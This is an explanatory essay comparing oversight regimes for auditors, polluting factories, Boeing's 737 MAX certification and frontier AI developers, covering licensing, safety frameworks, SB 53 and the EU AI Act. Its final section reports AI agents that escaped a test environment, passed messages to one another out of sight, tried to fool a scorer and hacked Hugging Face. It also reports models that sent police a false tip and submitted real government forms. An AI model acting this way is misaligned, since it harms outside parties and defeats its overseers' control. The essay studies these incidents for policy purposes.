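It is hard to tell whether inspections have improved audits, because a bad audit may look like a good one until the company collapses. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured investors' reactions instead. If investors trust a company's figures, its share price should move more when profits turn out higher or lower than expected. Oversight began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the researchers could compare companies already covered with others that were not.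 They found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once oversight had begun. But investors may have become more trusting without the audits getting any better. Leuz (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, also disclosed that he was an economic adviser to the PCAOB and that Gipper was a research fellow there.

Some foreign governments had refused to let American inspectors examine their auditors, even those who audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found that foreign auditors whom the inspectors could examine did better work than those they could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely, for instance, to warn that a client might go out of business. But the countries that kept inspectors out may have had weaker auditing for other reasons.

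Evidence from the United States is more mixed. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports that earlier research generally found little sign of improvement in American audits, but found that firms became more willing to report weaknesses in a client's internal controls after inspectors criticised their audits of such controls. Internal controls are the procedures companies use to prevent errors and fraud. Inspections have probably improved audits somewhat, especially in the areas inspectors criticised.

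The PCAOB has since lost some of its strength. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the measure failed in the Senate. Enforcement actions fell that year, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that a new SEC group may take over main responsibility for punishing auditors' misconduct. Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that in August the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represents investors.

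The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). He plans to revamp the inspections. His background does not prove regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates. Someone who has led large audits knows how they go wrong, but he may also sympathise with auditors who find inspections a nuisance. Investors can't easily tell whether his changes will improve inspections or just make them more lenient.

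### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested a more radical reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories had been required to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to be certified, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

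The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this type of audit. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept him. A central fund paid him 45,000 rupees, whatever he reported. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

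Near the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with the actual pollution:

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that engineers found there | 19% | 14% |
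| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Auditors hired by the plants they checked reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did.

Some audit firms worked at the same time for plants that had hired them and plants they had been assigned to. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at its assigned plants, so the more honest reporting under the new system was not simply due to better auditors joining it.

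About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The fall was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

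The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore helped most where the regulator was willing to act on them.

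The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together, and added the accuracy bonuses at the same plants a year later, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still invent readings if nobody repeated them, and repeat visits would help less if a plant could hire someone more lenient the following year. When the bonuses began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time.

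Gujarat's regulator approved changes to the system in 2012, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that the regulator's 2015 guidelines required random assignment. The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution, and very tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They warned that the results might fade if auditors and the engineers who checked them began to collude.

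Other industries could copy the payment system more easily than the repeat visits. In Gujarat, a second engineer could go to the same chimney and take the same reading. A financial auditor may need years to learn a large company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits. The proposed independence rules for AI auditors face the same difficulty. A randomly assigned inspector who did not understand an aircraft would still have to ask the manufacturer about it.

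### How the FAA delegates its decisions

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, is short of specialists, so it lets manufacturers' own staff make some decisions on its behalf, a practice called delegated certification. Boeing has a special unit for this work. Its members are Boeing employees, but they legally represent the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the rules or a finished aircraft is fit to fly. The FAA chooses which decisions to delegate and supervises the unit.

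The people who judge Boeing's aircraft depend on Boeing for their pay, and the FAA often depends on them to explain what they are judging. This arrangement can work well if those people are honest and the FAA knows which of their findings to question. It failed when Boeing changed a flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

### One function on the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated when both the nose angle was too high and the g-forces were abnormally strong, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

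In 2016, after test flights revealed similar handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover them. It dropped the g-force condition and let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down hard, repeatedly, while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA engineers said they had not known. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it in detail. In March 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The group agreed, believing that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed conditions. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of them of fraud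 the following year.

The FAA left the safety assessment of MCAS largely to Boeing. The assessment assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Boeing therefore did not classify the malfunction as catastrophic, a rating that would have required a design in which no single failure could cause it. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had described the result as catastrophic. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 without independently testing the assumption about pilots.

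In October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It issued instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor had repeatedly activated MCAS. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it return to service until November 2020.

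### What Congress found and changed

After an 18-month inquiry, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing and the FAA for the 346 deaths. Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020) quotes their report, which found faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". AirInsight (2020) recounts that some people at Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS, which the company dismissed or did too little to address. The House report came from one party, but its account of the FAA agrees with a 2019 review by an international group of regulators, who found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

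The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), also describes a case in which the FAA did have the necessary knowledge. FAA specialists thought that fragments from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, and they wanted the cables better protected. Boeing objected, and FAA managers overruled the specialists.

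Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each engineer who acts on its behalf, and it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating findings about critical design features. The Act also tries to protect these engineers from pressure by their employers. It addressed the main failures in the MCAS case but left delegation in place.

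An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, but that retaliation was still possible. An engineer might still have reason to worry that refusing an approval on the FAA's behalf would damage his career at Boeing.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had opened the panel to allow a repair, left no record of removing it, and closed it without replacing four bolts. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training and supervision of factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

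In 2019 the agency stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and FAA inspectors had been signing them since, so delegation does not explain this accident. An inspector looking at a finished cabin could not see that bolts were missing behind the wall. To catch the mistake, he would have needed to know what had happened earlier in the factory, but the record of it was missing.

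The Transportation Department inspector general's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) concluded that the FAA was not effectively overseeing Boeing's production. According to the aviation blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), the inspector general also criticised an attempt by FAA officials in August 2023 to give Boeing back some of its authority. The officials had used no objective criteria and had based their case for the larger 787 on only three inspections.

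From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. FAA (2026) reports that findings about production quality were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new aircraft of both types. These certificates do not show whether the design is sound, which was the question with MCAS.

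Alternating weeks allowed a reasonably fair comparison, because both sides certified similar aircraft from the same production system. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching, and the arrangement could not reveal defects that neither side found, such as missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

### How much expertise a regulator needs

Defenders of delegation argue that no regulator could employ enough specialists to do without it. View from the Wing counts about 400 FAA certification engineers and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told senators that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Yamat (2026) reports that the inspector general found the FAA had too few people even to oversee United Airlines' maintenance properly, and that it sometimes did virtual inspections when it should have visited. Boeing's engineers also learn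 about problems while designing the aircraft, and an outsider hired to repeat their work would be slower and might well be worse at it.

This is a good argument against checking everything, but to question MCAS the FAA needed only a few engineers who knew about the 2016 change and would ask what happened if the sensor failed, not 10,000 more people. After the crashes, the inspector general reported that the FAA still did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approved designs and was still short of engineering resources, according to a Bloomberg story republished by airfreight.news.

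The FAA could borrow the idea of random rechecks from Gujarat. Suppose Boeing's unit made n bad findings, and the FAA thoroughly rechecked a random 20% of all its findings. The chance of catching at least one would be about:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

If the unit habitually cut corners and made ten bad findings, the FAA would catch at least one about 89% of the time. But if the only bad finding was the one on MCAS, the chance of catching it would be 20%. To do better, the FAA needs experts who can recognise the few findings that deserve a closer look, and manufacturers have to tell those experts when a design changes. The FAA also needs managers who will back the experts when they refuse to approve something, which managers did not do over the rudder cables.

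## Rules for AI developers whose safety claims outsiders cannot test, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his. Senator John Kennedy suggested that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it badly, and asked the witnesses for two or three rules in plain English. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, including one to check whether it could copy itself and escape. He told another senator that the licence was meant for more powerful future systems, not existing ones.

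### What a licence would have covered

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) set out the idea in more detail. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper described two possible licences and suggested that governments require them only for the riskiest AI, and only if weaker rules proved inadequate.

A deployment licence would work much like drug approval. Before releasing a model widely, a company would have to show that it met safety standards. The company would test whether the model could do dangerous things, such as design a biological weapon, and whether it reliably did what the company intended. Outside experts would check the results. A company could not release a model whose severe risks it was unable to control. After release, the company would run a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, because users keep finding new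 things a model can do.

A development licence would apply before the company trained the model. Thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, and the company's own staff might already be using it. The company would have to secure its systems, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each large training run. Regulating research this way had precedents in American law, which requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft and makes laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs register and accept inspections.

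The paper proposed an agency with the power to fail a model, but it also acknowledged that nobody had a reliable set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Why critics feared protection for incumbents

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied to the licensing proposals in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that only a handful of companies would get licences, and could then dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They also said that lobbying for licences could itself be seen as regulatory capture.

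They also doubted that a government could enforce a licensing requirement for long. They estimated that training Falcon, then one of the best downloadable models, had cost less than $1 million. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years, and far too many organisations could afford one for a regulator to monitor them all.

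This objection is strong against licensing any fixed level of ability, but weaker against licensing whichever models are the most powerful at the time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the cost of training the most powerful models has been rising quickly, and that the training is hard to hide from the companies whose data centres it runs in. A licence might then delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few years, but that could still be useful if governments used the time to prepare.

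The worry that licensing would favour incumbents was also reasonable. A licence that costs $10 million to obtain is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but could sink a start-up. *Frontier AI Regulation* conceded that regulation can entrench large firms, and suggested subsidies for smaller ones. But the midwifery laws probably saved lives even though they also served the doctors who campaigned for them. The more serious problem was that nobody knew what an AI developer should have to learn.

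The law professor Daniel Ho and his colleagues examined licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. Stanford HAI's summary of their work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that a new agency could clash with existing ones, and that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are hard to put into practice. It describes incident reports and outside audits as more promising, since they could let the government check companies' claims without hiring a huge staff.

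Congress never created the licensing agency. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report some test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. When Altman returned to the Senate that May, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

### The rules companies wrote for themselves

Meanwhile, companies wrote their own rules. Anthropic published the first such safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to have one.

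In a framework, a company typically lists some dangerous abilities and says what it will do if a model acquires them. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had this ability, so it released the model with software that blocks dangerous conversations and tighter security against theft.

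In that case the framework led Anthropic to act before anyone was hurt. But the company had written the rule, chosen and graded the tests, and decided which safeguards were good enough, and it could also change the rule.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic pledged to stop developing and deploying more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive saw little sense in making such a commitment alone while competitors raced ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that Anthropic turned some other commitments, including a demanding security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry.

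GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. The new policy added regular Risk Reports, which assess the company's overall risks, and a public list of safety goals. Later changes gave outsiders slightly more power. Anthropic says that in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the right to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. By 8 July, the policy had changed four times since February, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

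The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. The second view goes too far, since the framework did lead to real safeguards in 2025. But the pledge to pause mattered most if keeping it would be very expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it because of what it might cost. Anthropic may be right that the public is no safer if one company pauses while its competitors continue. In that case, though, the pledge needed the support of a law or an agreement among companies, and Anthropic had neither.

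American nuclear operators policed each other because an accident at one plant could close every plant. An AI company can expect to win customers if a rival pauses, so it has less reason to help enforce the rival's promises.

### What the law now adds

California made part of this voluntary system law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, of certain kinds, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When releasing a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved.

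SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need permission. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge under SB 53. But a company cannot legally keep a promise on its website while secretly ignoring it.

Outsiders would probably learn of such a breach from an employee, much as the public learned about Bristol's surgeons from people inside the hospital. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees who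 found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The European Union went further with its AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, have had to document how the models work, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft, and test them using what the Act calls "standardised protocols". A company can show that it complies by following an official code of practice. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

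The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

| | SB 53 | EU duties for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | Normally more than 10²⁵ |
| Companies covered | Strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Any size |
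| Who decides what is safe enough | The company | The company, but the Commission can demand changes |
| Power to test a model | None in the Act | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million. California's maximum of $1 million would matter little to such a company, although the publicity might matter. Both laws also require companies to report serious incidents. By early October 2026 the Commission had held its powers for only about two months, so it was too soon to judge how it would use them.

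The future of SB 53 was also uncertain. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. By early October 2026, Congress had neither overridden SB 53 nor passed a similar national law.

### One claim in a safety case

At the 2023 hearing, the psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested that developers should have to make a "safety case" to get a licence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long used them. The developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, rather than just list the tests the system passed.

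*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares two arguments that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. The much stronger one is that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material to explode in any shape. The weaker one is that even if the core melted, it would be very unlikely to form the shape needed for an explosion. An outsider can see what the stronger argument depends on and ask for the fuel records.

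AI developers seldom have an argument as good as that. Suppose a company claims that its new model gives untrained people no useful help in making a biological weapon. It asks 200 volunteers to plan the steps, letting half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine. Specialists grade the plans without knowing who used the model, and the two groups do equally badly. The company has learned something about 200 volunteers, but to reach its conclusion about the public it needs several further claims:

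| Further claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteers got as much from the model as a criminal would | Skilled testers coached them | A criminal may have months to find better methods |
| People who write poor plans could not make the weapon | Specialists' experience | The model might help more with laboratory work than with planning |
| The public will use the model that the company tested | Records of each version | The company may update it, or a customer may retrain it |
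| The model did not hide its abilities | Other tests, including of its internal workings | It might recognise that it is being tested |

Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts "defeaters". They want developers to record each one in the case and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

They would also ask how likely the company would have been to get the same result if its claim were false. Suppose the company's experts are 90% confident that the model is safe in this respect. A safe model would pass the experiment 95% of the time, but the volunteers are so inexpert that a dangerous one would pass half the time. When the model passes, the odds that it is safe rise from 9 to 1 to:

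9 × 0.95/0.5 = 17 to 1

The experts should now be about 94% confident, so they have learned little from the experiment. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, the same result should raise their confidence to over 99%. An outsider who sees only that the model passed cannot tell which of these experiments the company ran.

### Where safety cases for AI could go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby worry most that people write safety cases to confirm what they already believe. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to stop looking for doubts. They suggest that somebody also write a counter-case arguing that the system is dangerous.

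They also warn against relying on tests from the outside, such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Developers rely on these tests because they cannot yet explain in detail how a model works. If red-teamers make 10,000 attempts and all of them fail, up to about 3 attempts in 10,000 might still succeed, by the same rule that limits drug trials. At that rate, if users make a million similar attempts a year, as many as 300 could succeed. Real attackers may also try things that no red-teamer thought of.

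Aircraft engineers aim to keep catastrophic failures to less than one in a billion flying hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Instead, they rely on understanding the design and adding backups so that no single fault can cause a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar approach for AI, with a simple, well-understood "guard" that checks what the model does and can block it. They found no mention of such methods in the company and government frameworks they examined in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic added software that blocks some of a model's output, but this software is also a trained AI system, so it is harder to vouch for than the guards Bloomfield and Rushby had in mind.

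A developer can also define the system too narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the accidents caused by modern aircraft systems, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX, came from mistakes about what the system should do, not from failures to do what engineers specified. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write jokes or run a chemical plant, so it cannot list everything that might go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby add that frameworks focus on extreme risks, although small failures can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system.

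### How AI differs from older regulated industries

Drug regulators also face unknown dangers, but they know where to look for most of them, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. Many drugs damage the liver, for example, and doctors have good ways to measure the damage. AI regulators have no comparable list of places to look, and some of the harms they worry about have never happened.

A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new test. If even small changes require one, companies will constantly be waiting for approval. If the regulator allows large changes without a new test, the public may be using a different product from the one it approved.

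Repeated testing also creates a problem, because developers learn what the tests reward. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which developers competed for high scores. Keeping the test questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. Because programs played all the companies and customers, the results give a reason to study real markets but are not evidence about them.

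Because there are few leading AI developers, a regulator can get to know each one well, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that drug-style approval may work only in an industry with few firms. But having few firms also makes comparison harder. Inspectors could compare Bristol's survival rates with those of other heart units, while an AI regulator may have only half a dozen companies, each with different models and tests.

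An AI regulator may see less of what developers do than a drug regulator sees of drug companies. Drug companies have to register their trials, while an AI developer can run a test on its own computers and tell nobody about a bad result. Even with registration, drug companies sometimes fail to deliver the evidence they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

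American government agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, but most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies that a regulator would supervise. When Senator Kennedy asked in 2023 who would be qualified to run the licensing agency, Altman offered to recommend people. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests rotating regulators' roles and making them wait before they take industry jobs. These rules would make capture less likely, but they might also discourage experts from joining a regulator that would already pay much less than the companies.

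### Regulating before anyone understands

Many of these difficulties are not new. Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers before most people on the rivers knew why boilers exploded, and doctors tested streptomycin without knowing how it killed bacteria. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards developed alongside the science of testing drugs. If the government had waited for that science to mature, companies would have had less reason to pay for it.

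This is a good reply to anyone who says AI is too new to regulate, but the steamboat laws also show its limits. Inspections had no detectable effect on explosions until the Act of 1852 introduced the pressure test. Inspectors could work without a full theory of explosions, but they needed a test whose result would still hold when the boat was on the river. AI regulators have tests of this kind for a few questions, such as whether hackers can break into a company's systems, but none that can show a model will not deceive its users next year.

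A regulator that cannot test a safety claim can still limit the damage if something goes wrong. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard and MIT could combine genes from different organisms. Biologists disagreed about the danger and had already paused some of the research. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a board of scientists, doctors, officials and other residents met twice a week that autumn to question researchers and debate safety rules. The resulting law, passed in February 1977, went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections.

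The board did not need to settle whether the new organisms were dangerous, because good containment would protect the neighbours either way. The rules did not drive the research away, since Cambridge soon became a centre of biotechnology. They may not have prevented any harm, because the epidemics some people feared never came. Containment is harder for AI developers, who earn most of their money by letting millions of people use their models. But before release, a company can still keep a model on a few secure computers while outsiders examine it.

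## Reporting and investigating AI incidents, 2025 to 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

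OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could break into software. Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents stuck on these began to look for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents found a place to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

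The agents soon worked out answers that would pass the test, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had reached them. Their attempts to fool this check led to the attack. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

### What the outside investigators could see

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

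The investigation was originally planned to last two days. OpenAI first shared about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and increased the total to about 1,300 records. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered the investigators' questions in some depth. METR revised its report significantly after each return visit, so the report would have been worse if the investigation had ended on schedule.

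The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The two organisations had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the planned fixes would work, or a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

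METR could therefore explain how the agents came to attack Hugging Face, but not how OpenAI came to run them in an environment they could escape. The NTSB could criticise the FAA over TWA Flight 514 because the NTSB had legal power to demand evidence and the FAA did not choose the NTSB's questions. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

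### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Losing control of a model or having one stolen counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophe, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

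The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and state officials said it fell below SB 53's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers had weakened the law's provision on hacking so that it applied only when someone was physically harmed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Since the attack, OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

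OpenAI did notify the European authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But as GovAI points out, the EU doesn't require an independent investigation, or require the developer to share the lessons with its competitors.

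New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates a state office to monitor them and enforce the law. An earlier version covered events that had only the potential to cause serious harm, but lawmakers later brought the Act closer to California's law. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. It also argues that a law that selects models by the computing power used to train them will miss many agents, because an agent's danger depends partly on its tools and how much it can do alone.

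### How long other victims waited

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In one case, 84 days passed before Australia learned of access to a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months. Another Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted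 one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the submissions to the government.

In Philadelphia, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident, as California's does, would have made almost no difference. It might even favor a careless developer over one that checks its records every day. To shorten such delays, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents, much as European airlines must monitor their flight data.

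### What companies told their investors

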